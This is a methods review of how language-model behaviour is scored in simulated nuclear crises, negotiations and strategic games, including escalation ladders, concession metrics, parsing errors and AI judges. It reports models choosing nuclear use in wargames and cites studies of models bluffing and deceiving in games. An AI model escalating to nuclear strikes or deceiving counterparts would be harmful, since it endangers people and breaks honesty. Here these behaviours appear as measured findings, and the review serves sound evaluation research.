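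Under these rules, a player that cares only about winning has no reason to choose any of the eight concessions. The models never chose one, which is good evidence that they pursued victory even when that meant threatening or using nuclear weapons in a simulation. It is much weaker evidence that they would refuse to compromise in a crisis where doing so could benefit both sides.

A small experiment at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had a similar result. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a game in which AI players acted for two nuclear powers with a border dispute. When the players set their own goals, they avoided war, even after the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson suggest that a game's objectives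 may cause escalation, whereas others attribute it to Cold War strategy in the training texts. They ran each version only a few times, and their players wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, so they can't tell which difference from Payne's design mattered. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying the goals and the type of moves.

A fixed menu of options can also hide partial concessions. Most of Payne's concession options are unilateral, such as withdrawing 50 kilometers, and none is a joint withdrawal. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to choose among five responses to a nuclear crisis, from no escalation to nuclear use. When they added "None of the above" to a sample of these questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 responses. Across all the benchmark's topics, models that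 rejected the listed options tended to combine them or attach conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure.

A broader definition of yielding that counts de-escalation gives a rate above zero even in Payne's data. Models de-escalated 25% of the time after an opponent took an action at the nuclear level. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) presents this figure as the response to nuclear use, but it also covers lesser steps such as nuclear signaling. For actions at 450 or above, Payne gives 18% in one place and 14% (4 of 28 cases) in another.

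### What deadlines and accidents explain

GPT-5.2's jump from 175 to 900 suggests that a deadline can turn a restrained model into an aggressive one. However, the games with and without deadlines also used different scenarios. The open-ended games involved a test of an alliance or a shift in power between two states, while the games with deadlines involved a race for minerals, a military standoff, the survival of a government or an expected nuclear attack. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario, but argues that the models behaved consistently enough across scenarios to make the deadline the likelier explanation.

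GPT-5.2's results within the deadline games suggest that the story mattered as well. It played each of the four scenarios twice:

| Scenario | Deadline | GPT-5.2's peak severity in its two games |
|---|---|---|
| Race for minerals | 15 turns | 450 and 725 |
| Standoff | 12 turns | 850 and 950 |
| Government survival | 20 turns | 725 and 1000 |
| Fear of a first strike | 15 turns | 950 and 1000 |

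Its peaks were lowest in the mineral race, which involves no threat to the state's existence, and highest in the scenario that urges a nuclear first strike. Both scenarios have a 15-turn limit, so the length of the deadline can't explain the difference. Jensen and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2. When they added sentences describing a threat to the state's survival and raising the option of a strategic nuclear strike, the share of its answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons rose by 4.2 percentage points. The story can therefore affect this model even when the time limit stays the same, although the effect was small.

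There is also some evidence that the deadline had an effect. Even in the mineral race, GPT-5.2's peaks were at or above the highest it reached in any open-ended game. Payne also mentions earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario without an enforced deadline, in which GPT-5.2 held back, but reports no figures for them. Playing each scenario both with and without a deadline would separate the deadline's effect from the scenario's more clearly.

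Accidents explain some of the highest scores. They happened 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games, and could only make an action more severe. Moving up one rung turns a nuclear threat, at 350, into a nuclear strike. The higher a model rated the risk of miscalculation, the more likely its severity score was to be raised by chance. The probability of an accident was 5% if the model rated the risk as low, 10% if medium and 15% if high.

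GPT-5.2 never chose Strategic Nuclear War. Both of its scores of 1000 came from accidents, after it had chosen 725 in one game and 950 in the other. The median of its eight deadline peaks can be recalculated with the actions it chose:

| | Peaks in order | Median |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 450, 725, 725, 850, 950, 950, 1000, 1000 | 900 |
| With the two chosen actions | 450, 725, 725, 725, 850, 950, 950, 950 | 787.5 |

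The corrected median assumes that GPT-5.2 had not taken a more severe action earlier in those two games, and other accidents may have raised some of the remaining peaks. It is still more than four times the open-ended median of 175, so the two accidents account for only part of the increase. The deadline games were also shorter, averaging 11.1 turns compared with 21.6 in the open-ended games, so GPT-5.2 had fewer chances to reach a high peak.

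An accident can also make an honest player look deceptive. In the government-survival game, GPT-5.2 signaled 725 on turn 19 and chose 725, but an accident raised its action to 1000, which created an unintended gap of 275 points between its signal and its final action. Researchers who use random accidents should store the chosen and final actions separately, and score a model's behavior on the chosen one.

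### How the choice of measure changes the ranking

Peak severity, average severity and the share of conceding moves describe different things. Here are three imaginary players, each with ten turns on Payne's ladder:

| Player | Actions | Peak | Average | Conceding moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 950 once, −15 once, 0 eight times | 950 | 93.5 | 10% |
| B | 125 ten times | 125 | 125 | 0% |
| C | 450 five times, −15 five times | 450 | 217.5 | 50% |

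Player A is the most aggressive by peak, C by average, and B by share of conceding moves, where it has the smallest. C has the highest average even though it concedes most often, because its five nuclear strikes outweigh its five small concessions.

The average also depends on the spacing of the ladder. If the 30 options were numbered from 1 to 30, the averages would be 10.8 for A, 21 for B and 16 for C, which would put B ahead of C. The order of the peaks would stay the same, because it depends only on how the actions are ranked. But a single accident can determine a peak, while it has less effect on an average over many turns.

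The models in Payne's tournament change places in the same way:

| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games with an action at 450 or above | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Games with an action at 850 or above | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Games that reached 1000 | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Games in which the model chose 1000 | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| Average severity, open-ended games | 187 | 183 | 78 |
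| Average severity, deadline games | 198 | 180 | 200 |
| Actions at least 50 points below the signal | 10.5% | 25.8% | 14.8% |
| Conceding moves | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Claude ranks as the most aggressive model at the 450 threshold and the least aggressive at 1000, while GPT-5.2 ranks the opposite way. Excluding accidents, only Gemini reached 1000, in one game. With 14 results per model, that difference is too small to tell the three apart. A model that never chose 1000 in 14 independent games could still have a true rate of choosing it as high as 23%, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval.

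In the deadline games, GPT-5.2 and Claude had almost the same average severity. GPT-5.2's published median peak of 900 is higher than Claude's median of about 850, but its corrected median of 787.5 is lower. Gemini most often did less than it had announced, a kind of backing down that the count of conceding moves leaves out. The overall percentages also mix different conditions, since Gemini played 10 of its 14 games with a deadline and Claude played only 6.

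Jensen and colleagues avoid the spacing problem by reporting how often a model chose each response instead of averaging severity values. Of all the models, Gemini 3.1 Pro most often chose not to escalate (58% of its answers), but it also most often chose to use nuclear weapons (1.9%). Averaging would have combined these results into one moderate score.

They also asked every question five times, and all five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For DeepSeek-V3.2, 78% of the answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons came from prompts to which it gave a non-nuclear answer in another run. Payne's 21 games covered seven scenarios and six pairings of models, which left little room to check whether a model would back down if it replayed the same game.

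## Measuring concessions in negotiation

An agent in a standoff either backs down or holds out, but a negotiator can give way a little at a time. The simplest measure is the share of its room for concession that it gave up:

$$\text{concession share} = \frac{\text{final price} - \text{opening offer}}{\text{limit} - \text{opening offer}}$$

If a house buyer opens at $225,000, could pay up to $235,000 and ends at $230,000, it has conceded $5,000 out of a possible $10,000, or half. Researchers can calculate this fraction in an experiment because they set the buyer's limit.

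The share depends on the opening offer. If the buyer had opened at 215 and paid the same 230, it would have conceded 15 of the 20 between its opening offer and its maximum of 235, or 75%. A high share can therefore come from a bold opening offer rather than a soft negotiator, so it should be reported with the final price. If the seller's minimum is 225, any price between 225 and 235 leaves both sides better off than no deal. At 230, each side gets half of the 10 at stake, whatever the buyer's opening offer was.

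### Early and late concessions

Two buyers with the same concession share can differ in when they gave way. Faratin, Sierra and Jennings (1998) described this timing with a curve in *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents*. They meant it as a rule by which software agents could make offers, and researchers later used it to describe negotiators too. In its simplest form, the offer in round t of a negotiation with a deadline of T rounds is:

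$$\text{offer}(t) = \text{opening} + \left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^{1/\beta} (\text{limit} - \text{opening})$$

These are the offers of three buyers that open at 225, have a limit of 235 and face a deadline of ten rounds:

| β | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 8 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (late conceder) | 225.0 | 225.3 | 228.3 | 235 |
| 1 (steady) | 227.0 | 230.0 | 233.0 | 235 |
| 5 (early conceder) | 232.2 | 233.7 | 234.6 | 235 |

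Faratin and colleagues call agents that concede late "Boulware" and those that concede early "Conceder." If the seller holds out until the deadline, all three buyers have a concession share of 100%.

*Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (Nguyen, Wang and Bras, 2026) tested how the timing of concessions affects a broker's savings. For each strategy, a simulated broker held 21,000 negotiations over the price of truck journeys with five types of rule-based carrier. Savings are the share of the price range that the broker kept. In the last column, a failed negotiation counts as zero savings.

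| β | Agreements | Savings per deal | Savings per negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 66.0% | 0.722 | 0.48 |
| 1.0 | 68.4% | 0.691 | 0.47 |
| 2.0 | 72.3% | 0.636 | 0.46 |

Holding out looks much better per deal than per negotiation, because savings per deal exclude the deals the broker lost by holding out.

### Concession rates against two opponents

A share of a price range doesn't work when the agents negotiate over several issues at once, or when they fail to agree and there is no final price. Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker (2011) proposed a more general concession rate in *Towards a Quantitative Concession-Based Classification Method of Negotiation Strategies*. They score every possible contract from 0 to 1 by its value to the agent. Let m be the value of the worst contract that the agent itself proposed, and f the value to the agent of its opponent's favorite contract, which it could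 always get by giving in completely. The concession rate is:

$$CR = \frac{1 - \max(m, f)}{1 - f}$$

If the opponent's favorite contract is worth 0.2 to the agent, and the agent's lowest demand was worth 0.6, the rate is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5.

Baarslag and colleagues measured this rate for 13 strategies against two simple opponents. One lowered its demands at a steady pace, and the other, the hardliner, never moved. These are six of the results:

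| Strategy | Against the steady conceder | Against the hardliner |
|---|---|---|
| Hardliner | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Agent K, winner of a 2010 competition | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Boulware (β = 0.2) | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Conceder (β = 2) | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Random offers | 0.97 | 1.00 |

Boulware exploited the opponent that conceded, but it gave in to the one that didn't. Tit-for-tat did the opposite, because it matched its opponent. Testing against only one kind of opponent would not have revealed this difference. The four best agents in the competition all had concession rates of 0.20 or less against the steady conceder, and Baarslag and colleagues conclude that a successful agent should compete hardest against cooperative opponents.

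The concession rate depends only on an agent's lowest demand. The strategy with the highest rates proposes contracts at random, regardless of its own preferences, so given enough time it will propose one that is terrible for itself. The rate also leaves out the offers an agent accepts, so an agent that never lowers its demands but then accepts a terrible offer has a concession rate of 0.

### A curve fitted to offers for a house

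*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) applies a new concession curve to language models. The task comes from *Language of Bargaining* (Heddaya, Dworkin and colleagues, 2023), in which people negotiated the price of a house. The asking price is 240, the seller's private minimum is 225 and the buyer's private maximum is 235. Shah and colleagues ran 100 negotiations for each of four small OpenAI models, with the same model playing both sides, and compared them with the human data.

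They argue that the curve of Faratin and colleagues is too simple because many negotiators hold firm, then move, then hold firm again. (They also print its labels the wrong way round, with "conceder" for small exponents.) Their alternative uses the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1:

$$y(x) = d + b \tanh(ax - c)$$

Here, y is the offer in turn x. The parameter a sets how abruptly the offers move, b is half of the total movement, c shifts the movement earlier or later, and d is the middle of the curve. Shah and colleagues fitted one curve to the buyer's offers and one to the seller's in each negotiation, then derived two scores from the curves.

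Burstiness is meant to capture the peak speed of concession. It multiplies |a| by b after rescaling each to run from 0 to 1 across all the negotiations in the dataset. An agent's score therefore depends on the most extreme negotiation in the set. Suppose |a| and b are both halfway up their ranges, giving a burstiness of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the researchers add a negotiation with a larger |a| that doubles its range, the score drops to about 0.125, even though the agent's offers haven't changed.

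The Concession-Rigidity Index is meant to show how much of the negotiation passed without rapid concession:

$$CRI = 1 - \frac{1.32}{|a|\,T}$$

T is the number of turns, and 1.32/|a| is the length of the period of rapid concession. With ten turns and a = 0.66, this period lasts two turns and the index is 0.8, which counts as rigid. With a = 0.165, it lasts eight turns and the index is 0.2, which counts as flexible. The constant 1.32 is doubtful because it corresponds to two thirds of peak speed, while Shah and colleagues define rapid concession as at least half of peak speed, which would give 1.76.

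The index doesn't depend on b, so it doesn't measure how much an agent conceded. A buyer that raises its offer by 100 dollars in total gets the same score as one that raises it by 10,000 dollars with the same timing. Shah and colleagues give the range of the index as 0 to 1, but it is negative whenever |a|T is below 1.32. Very steady concessions produce these negative values, because the curve approaches a straight line only as |a| approaches zero.

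### Testing the index on an agent that never moves

Suppose a buyer offers 225 five times in a row. The curve fits perfectly with d = 225 and b = 0. But when b is zero, the tanh term disappears from the formula, and every value of a fits equally well:

| a | Fit to the offers | Index |
|---|---|---|
| 0.266 | Perfect | 0.008 |
| 1 | Perfect | 0.74 |
| 10 | Perfect | 0.97 |

The most stubborn buyer possible can therefore get almost any score, depending on where the fitting software starts its search.

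Shah and colleagues also define the index as the fraction of turns in which an agent refuses to concede or repeats an earlier offer. By this definition, the flat series gets the maximum score of 1. High scores mean rigidity under both definitions, but the two can give opposite results for the same offers.

This problem may affect one of the paper's main examples. The table shows the medians for negotiations in natural language, where "anchor" is the fitted value of d:

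| Negotiators | Final price | Buyer's anchor | Seller's anchor | Buyer's index | Seller's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 230.0 | 230.5 | 229.5 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 225.0 | 225.0 | 228.0 | 0.008 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 225.0 | 225.0 | 227.0 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| o4-mini | 226.3 | 225.0 | 226.5 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 228.5 | 225.0 | 227.5 | 0.39 | 0.61 |

Shah and colleagues interpret the GPT-4.1-mini buyer's index of 0.008 as a sign of over-compliance. Their results also describe the anchor as the opening offer, which would mean that the median buyer opened at 225 and bought at 225, the lowest price the seller could accept. The buyer's concession share would then be 0% and the seller's 100%, because only the seller moved, from 228 to 225. By the index, however, the buyer is flexible and the seller is fairly rigid. The GPT-4.1-nano buyer moved the most but has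 the highest rigidity score of the four.

However, the anchors may not be opening offers. The median human buyer has a higher anchor than the median human seller, so if these were opening offers, the two would have had nothing left to negotiate. When introducing the curve, Shah and colleagues describe d as its center, which fits the human figures better. If d is the center, GPT-4.1-mini's buyer may have started below 225 and moved up. Medians can also hide movement in individual negotiations. Settling the question would require the raw offers, not just the published scores.

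Another reason for caution is that the models' negotiations lasted five or six turns on average, and a curve with four adjustable parameters can pass close to almost any five points.

### What the comparison with people shows

The final prices are better evidence because they don't depend on the fitted curves. People settled at a median of 230, halfway between the two limits, while three of the four models settled within 1.3 of the seller's minimum. Shah and colleagues attribute this to the models' failure to reason about the other side. A simpler possible explanation is that the buyer was following its instructions. The buyer prompts printed in the paper, which come from a follow-up experiment, give a "target price" of 225, so a buyer that gets 225 has fully met its goal.

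The follow-up experiment gave one or both sides a stronger or weaker bargaining position. For example, one seller faced high demand and was in no hurry, while another had to sell in a recession "come what may." With a full description of the house in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini's median price was 225 in all six scenarios. GPT-4.1-nano's was 235 in five of them, including the one with a desperate seller. These prices are good evidence that the two models largely ignored their position.

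The human data also show that the number of offers is a poor measure of concession. Heddaya and colleagues had people negotiate by voice or by exchanging only numbers. The average price was almost identical (229.8 and 229.9), but people made 6 new offers per negotiation when they could talk and 18 when they couldn't. For the numbers-only negotiations, Shah and colleagues list 5.1 turns, while Heddaya and colleagues counted 29.2. The two papers must be counting different things, which matters because T is part of the index.

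### Withdrawn offers

All of these curves assume that offers move in one direction, but language models sometimes take an offer back. Nguyen and colleagues counted these retractions in their freight simulation, where the broker's target price changed once during each negotiation. A 20-billion-parameter model, GPT-OSS, withdrew an offer 2.64 times per negotiation on average. Brokers that followed a fixed concession curve averaged between 0.07 and 0.26 withdrawals, and a version designed to prevent retractions made none. The model's prompt told it to concede gradually but didn't forbid it to withdraw an offer. The single change of target can explain some of the retractions, but probably not most of them.

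Concession measures give different results when a negotiator retracts a concession. Suppose a broker with a limit of 2,000 dollars offers 1,800, then 1,950, then 1,850. Its last offer is 25% of the way from its first offer to its limit, while its most generous offer was 75% of the way. Baarslag and colleagues' concession rate would use the higher figure, even though that offer is no longer available. Researchers can report both figures, along with the number of retractions.

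### More than the share of deals

A negotiator can reach a deal every time by accepting any offer, so the share of deals reached is a weak measure of skill. It also no longer distinguishes between most models. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), Liang and Xu ran 9,840 supply contract negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, and 98.9% ended in agreement. But in 19.2% of the negotiations between models in the weakest tier, one side accepted a contract that lost it money. The figure was 0.6% for the middle tier and zero for the strongest. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), agents agreed in 159 of 162 negotiations, but 15.1% of the time they accepted a deal that left them worse off.

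Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the available gain each agent captured in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*. A buyer with a limit of 235 that pays 228 to a seller with a minimum of 225 captures 7 of the 10 available, for a score of 0.7. A failed negotiation scores 0. They tested 13 models in 1,800 negotiations each, some of which had no possible deal. Every model faced the same simulated opponents, which set their prices by formula, so differences in scores come from the models rather than their opponents. The table covers only the negotiations where a deal was possible. Its last two rows show simple programs that move a fixed share of the remaining distance to their limit with each offer.

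| Agent | Deals reached | Share of the gain captured |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.694 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 0.606 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 0.522 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 0.189 |
| Concedes 30% each time | 99.9% | 0.387 |
| Concedes 1% each time | 92.2% | 0.273 |

Doubao reached the most deals of any model but captured less value than every other model except GPT-4o-mini, which did worse than both programs. The program that conceded faster captured more than the other, even counting only successful negotiations, but in the competition that Baarslag and colleagues studied, the best agents conceded little. Some simulated opponents in the newer test react to how the agent concedes, so a low concession rate isn't good or bad in itself.

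Zhang and colleagues also varied whether the opponents' messages gave honest signs of their attitude. All 13 models captured less when they had this information, by between 0.009 and 0.063, even though it should have helped them. The researchers attribute this to models conceding too much to a friendly opponent and reacting badly to pressure. Their rules forbid agents to withdraw an offer, so this benchmark can't detect the retractions that Nguyen and colleagues found.

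### Generosity, weakness or a good trade

A seller that gives up most of its bargaining range may be favoring the buyer or negotiating badly. When a model plays against itself, the results can't show which side is unusual. Liang and Xu found that buyers captured 70% of the gain when Alibaba's Qwen models played both roles, compared with 50% for Google's models and 40% for OpenAI's. Qwen's result could come from tough buyers or soft sellers, but the strongest Qwen model kept only 27% of the gain when selling to other companies' models, which points to soft sellers.

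Liang and Xu's loss-making contracts seem to reflect weak negotiating ability more than generosity. Only the least capable models accepted them, and it is unlikely that only those models would be generous enough to take a loss on purpose. Liang and Xu's results also conflict with the claim by Shah and colleagues that better models don't negotiate better. Shah and colleagues compared only small models from one company, so they had little chance of seeing an improvement.

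When a negotiation covers several issues, a large concession on one of them can also be a good trade. Suppose a buyer and a seller negotiate over price and delivery date. Price is worth 80 points to the seller and 20 to the buyer, and the reverse is true of delivery. If they split both issues evenly, each gets 50 points. If the seller gives in completely on delivery and the buyer on price, each gets 80. The seller has conceded 100% on one of two issues, but only 20% of the value it could have had. Negotiators call this kind of trade log-rolling. *A Classification of Bargaining Steps and their Impact on Negotiation Outcomes* (Filzmoser and Vetschera, 2008) analyzed several years of online negotiations and found that log-rolling improved the results, while hard insistence made them worse.

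To find out whether language models make such trades, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) scored each new offer in two ways in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*. Two agents negotiated the sale of a car, with ten terms such as price, delivery, color and warranty. One score, c, measures movement toward what the agent believes the other side wants, and the other, g, measures movement toward the agent's own priorities:

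$$c = \sum_f \max(0,\ d_f \Delta_f) \qquad g = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \text{sign}(\theta_k)\,\Delta_k$$

$\Delta$ is the change in a term since the agent's last offer, as a fraction of the agent's full range. In the first formula, $d_f$ is 1 if the agent believes the other side wants more of term f and −1 if it believes the other side wants less. Another language model extracts these beliefs from the agent's written reasoning. In the second formula, K is the number of top priorities and the sign of $\theta_k$ is the direction the agent prefers.

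Suppose a seller cares most about price and down payment and believes the buyer wants a lower price. It cuts the price by 0.2, so c is 0.2. If it asks for nothing in return, g is −0.2/2 = −0.1. If it also raises the down payment by 0.3, g is (−0.2 + 0.3)/2 = 0.05, which indicates that the seller got something in return for its concession. But the formula weights all top priorities equally, so g can be positive even when the agent loses more than it gains from the trade.

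Agents built on Qwen3-235B usually conceded without compensation. On turns when they moved toward the other side's wishes, g was typically near zero or negative. Some of this is unavoidable, because both sides care about terms such as price, and conceding on them lowers g by definition. But the final deals show the same pattern. Sellers that gave up their preferred car model or interior got almost the same price as sellers that didn't (less than 1,000 dollars apart).

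Cosentino and colleagues also gave some agents a ranked list of the other side's priorities. When only the seller had this list, its average score fell from 0.446 to 0.402, which could be chance, while the buyer's rose from 0.650 to 0.719. The sellers' reasoning showed that they understood what the buyers wanted and used the information mainly to accommodate the buyers. The researchers then required both agents to name something to give and something to ask for before each offer. Among pairs that knew each other's priorities, the share of negotiations that failed rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals they reached were no more efficient.

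## Turning transcripts into scores

When software misreads a model's replies, the errors can look just like the model's behavior. The best-documented case is in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), where Mateo Pechon-Elkins and Jon Chun checked a paper they had released earlier that year against the raw replies and withdrew several of its main findings.

### Empty replies recorded as defections

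Seven models played 1,855 games of five types, against one another and against copies of themselves. The software limited each reply to 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Reasoning models produce hidden reasoning before their visible answer, and that reasoning counted toward the limit. When the reasoning alone reached the limit, the visible reply was empty, and the software recorded a fixed move as if the model had chosen it.

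In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the fixed move was defection. Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model, gave empty replies for 1,498 of its 1,920 moves, or 78%. Its recorded cooperation rate fell from 77% to 5% during the game. The first version of the paper described this as "strategic defection timing." GPT-5-mini gave the only other empty replies in this game, 19 in total.

These are the figures for all seven models together:

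| Rounds | Moves | Empty replies | Cooperation as recorded | Cooperation in valid replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1,600 | 82 | 89.7% | 94.5% |
| 5–6 | 1,600 | 202 | 82.0% | 93.8% |
| 9–10 | 1,600 | 239 | 76.1% | 89.4% |
| 11–15 | 4,000 | 603 | 76.0% | 89.5% |

Recorded cooperation fell by about 14 percentage points, while cooperation in valid replies fell by only 5. Most of the recorded decline came from the growing number of empty replies. If the software had counted empty replies as cooperation instead, the recorded rate for the last five rounds would have been 91%.

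The token limit did more damage in a bluffing game called Strategic Claim. Each player receives a private number from 1 to 6 and announces a number at least as high. Announcing a higher number is a bluff, which the opponent can challenge. The software replaced empty replies with an announcement of 1, which is never a bluff. It replaced 99.5% of Kimi K2's moves and 86% of GPT-5-mini's this way.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun measured how often players bluffed when their number was 3 or lower. The recorded rate was 0.344 by the last two rounds, and the first version of the paper presented this as convergence on a theoretical target of 0.340. The close match came from two unrelated errors. The recorded rate included invalid replies, and the rate in valid replies was 0.515. The researchers had also derived the target from payoffs that differed from those in the game, and the correct equilibrium rate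 is 2/3.

Some replies from Gemini 2.5 Flash broke off before the answer, and the software recorded stray text from them as moves. A check for empty replies would have missed these errors. In a game where two players try to say the same word, the second most common word they seemed to agree on was "word". The researchers therefore count a move as valid only if the recorded action matches one they can recover from the raw reply.

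### What to do with an unreadable reply

*MINDGAMES* (2026) describes a competition with 944 submitted agents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the software replaced invalid moves with cooperation, so a broken agent looked trusting. The game had no recorded errors in 1,012 final-stage matches, partly because of these automatic corrections.

The software in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) asks agents to choose A or B. If the reply contains other text, the software takes the first A or B that stands alone, so it would record "A careful player would choose B" as A. If it finds neither letter, it records B and an error, then ends the game after that round. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026) uses a stricter rule and never infers an action from keywords. If its software can't read a reply, it asks the model once more, then excludes the round if the second reply is also unreadable.

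Excluding unreadable replies is usually better than inventing moves for them, but it can bias the result. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025), most of the unreadable answers came from a few models. Some of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's unreadable answers were refusals to call a person "good" or "bad" based on limited information. A model in a conflict experiment might refuse to choose between attacking and surrendering, and excluding its refusals would leave only the situations in which it chose a move.

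A simple check is to calculate the cooperation rate twice, once counting every unreadable reply as cooperation and once as defection. Affonso excluded fewer than 1% of replies for every model and game, so the two rates would differ by less than one percentage point. For Kimi K2 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, they would differ by 78 points, so the data show very little about how it plays.

### Ratings distorted by silent opponents

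Excluding a silent model from the results doesn't repair the games it played, because its opponents' scores depend on the invented moves. Pechon-Elkins and Chun call this the "zombie-opponent effect." They rated models on a scale like the one used in chess, where a lead of 50 points corresponds to winning about 57% of games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the invented defections exploited opponents that cooperated, which lowered the other models' ratings by 116 to 144 points. In Strategic Claim, the silent models were easy to beat, which raised the other models' ratings:

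| Model | Rating from recorded games | Rating from valid games |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1720 | 1562 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1693 | 1517 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1656 | 1507 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1574 | 1426 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1530 | 1488 |

The ratings of the two Gemini models changed by different amounts, which reversed their order.

The distortion also contributed to the original paper's most prominent result. Models that did well at Strategic Claim seemed to do badly at predicting a partner's confidence, with a correlation of −0.95. Only four models had enough valid replies in both games. For those four, the correlation is −0.98 with ratings from the recorded games but −0.36 with ratings from valid games. With four models, even a perfect correlation could not be statistically significant, so the researchers withdrew the finding.

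*MINDGAMES* found a similar problem in Secret Mafia, a game of hidden roles. The top-ranked agent among the smaller models made errors in 4 of its 130 games, but its opponents made errors in 129, and 61 games ended because an opponent forfeited. The paper suggests that if more than about 30% of games contain errors and games typically end before half their expected length, a ranking should be treated as a measure of how well agents survive other agents' failures.

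### Missing data recorded as zeros

The second error in the original paper was in the analysis. Pechon-Elkins and Chun tested whether Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini would bluff as often when the prompt described Strategic Claim differently. The original prompt used a narrative style, a second version described the rules in academic language, and a third gave little more than the payoffs. Each model played ten games against itself with each prompt.

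The first version of the paper reported that bluffing disappeared completely with both new prompts. In fact, the analysis program read past moves from a field that the software had left out of the logs for those prompts. It found no moves and reported a bluff rate of 0.0, although the average of an empty list is undefined. The replies themselves were almost flawless, with 1,199 valid moves out of 1,200. These are the corrected rates:

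| Model | Original prompt | Academic prompt | Minimal prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.588 | 0.589 | 0.577 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.079 | 0.674 | 0.650 |

The new prompts had no effect on Claude Haiku but made GPT-4o-mini bluff about eight times as often, the opposite of the published finding. The cause of the increase is uncertain because the new prompts both dropped the word "bluff" and added the range of legal announcements for the player's current number. Results from two models in one game also can't show how common such effects are, which requires the wider evidence on framing.

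### Messages scored by another model

Threats, promises and lies appear in free text, so researchers often have another language model, the judge, label them. The judge's instructions affect the results. Xie and colleagues allow only one label per message, so a message that contains both a promise and a threat can count as only one of them. Their deception label also requires the judge to decide whether the agent misled others intentionally.

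To check a judge, researchers have people label a sample of the same messages. The percentage of matching labels is a poor measure when a label is rare. If people find five threats in 100 messages and the judge finds none, they agree on 95% of messages even though the judge missed every threat. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

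Kappa is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. In *Lies We Can See* (2026), a study of deceptive agents, kappa was 0.79 between people and 0.71 between people and the AI judge. Readers need the first figure to interpret the second, because a judge can't agree closely with people who disagree with one another. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) used GPT-4.5 to score how dominant negotiators' prompts were, but checked those scores against only one author's ratings, so it has no measure of agreement between people.

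Using several judges helps identify doubtful cases. In *Four Bridges* (2026), three models from different companies labeled the messages in a deception game, and the resulting classifications matched in 346 of 392 cases. But models can share a misunderstanding, so the researchers also had three people classify a sample of 24 runs.

Even a fairly accurate judge can give a badly wrong rate. Suppose 5% of messages contain threats, and the judge recognizes 90% of threats and 90% of harmless messages. It correctly flags 4.5% of all messages and wrongly flags another 9.5%, for a reported threat rate of 14%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a standard correction:

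$$\text{corrected rate} = \frac{\text{reported rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Sensitivity is the share of real threats that the judge classifies as threats, and specificity is the share of harmless messages that it classifies as harmless. Here the corrected rate is (0.14 + 0.9 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.05, the true value. Researchers have to estimate both sensitivity and specificity from a sample of human-labeled messages, and Lee and colleagues' method includes the uncertainty from this sample in the confidence interval.

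The correction can fail when researchers compare two models, because a judge may grade one model's writing more accurately than the other's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had judges grade two models' answers to exam questions. For the same judge on biology questions, the denominator of the formula was 0.53 for one model's answers and 0.18 for the other's. Using one set of error rates for both models can make the worse model look better. A study that compares how often two models make threats should therefore have people label messages from both.

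### Why agents in one run are not independent

If a researcher counts each move or agent, rather than each run, as an independent observation, the results will look more precise than they are, even if every label is correct. Statisticians call this mistake pseudoreplication.

In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) tested whether copies of one model remain interchangeable after they interact. Eight copies received private briefings, discussed a budget for 30 rounds, and answered a short personality questionnaire before and after. Their answers changed by 0.92 points more than those of copies with the same briefings but no discussion, or about 0.18 points for each of five traits. Copies that wrote alone for as long changed by about 0.7 points more than copies that did nothing, so much of the effect may come from having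 a long history in the prompt.

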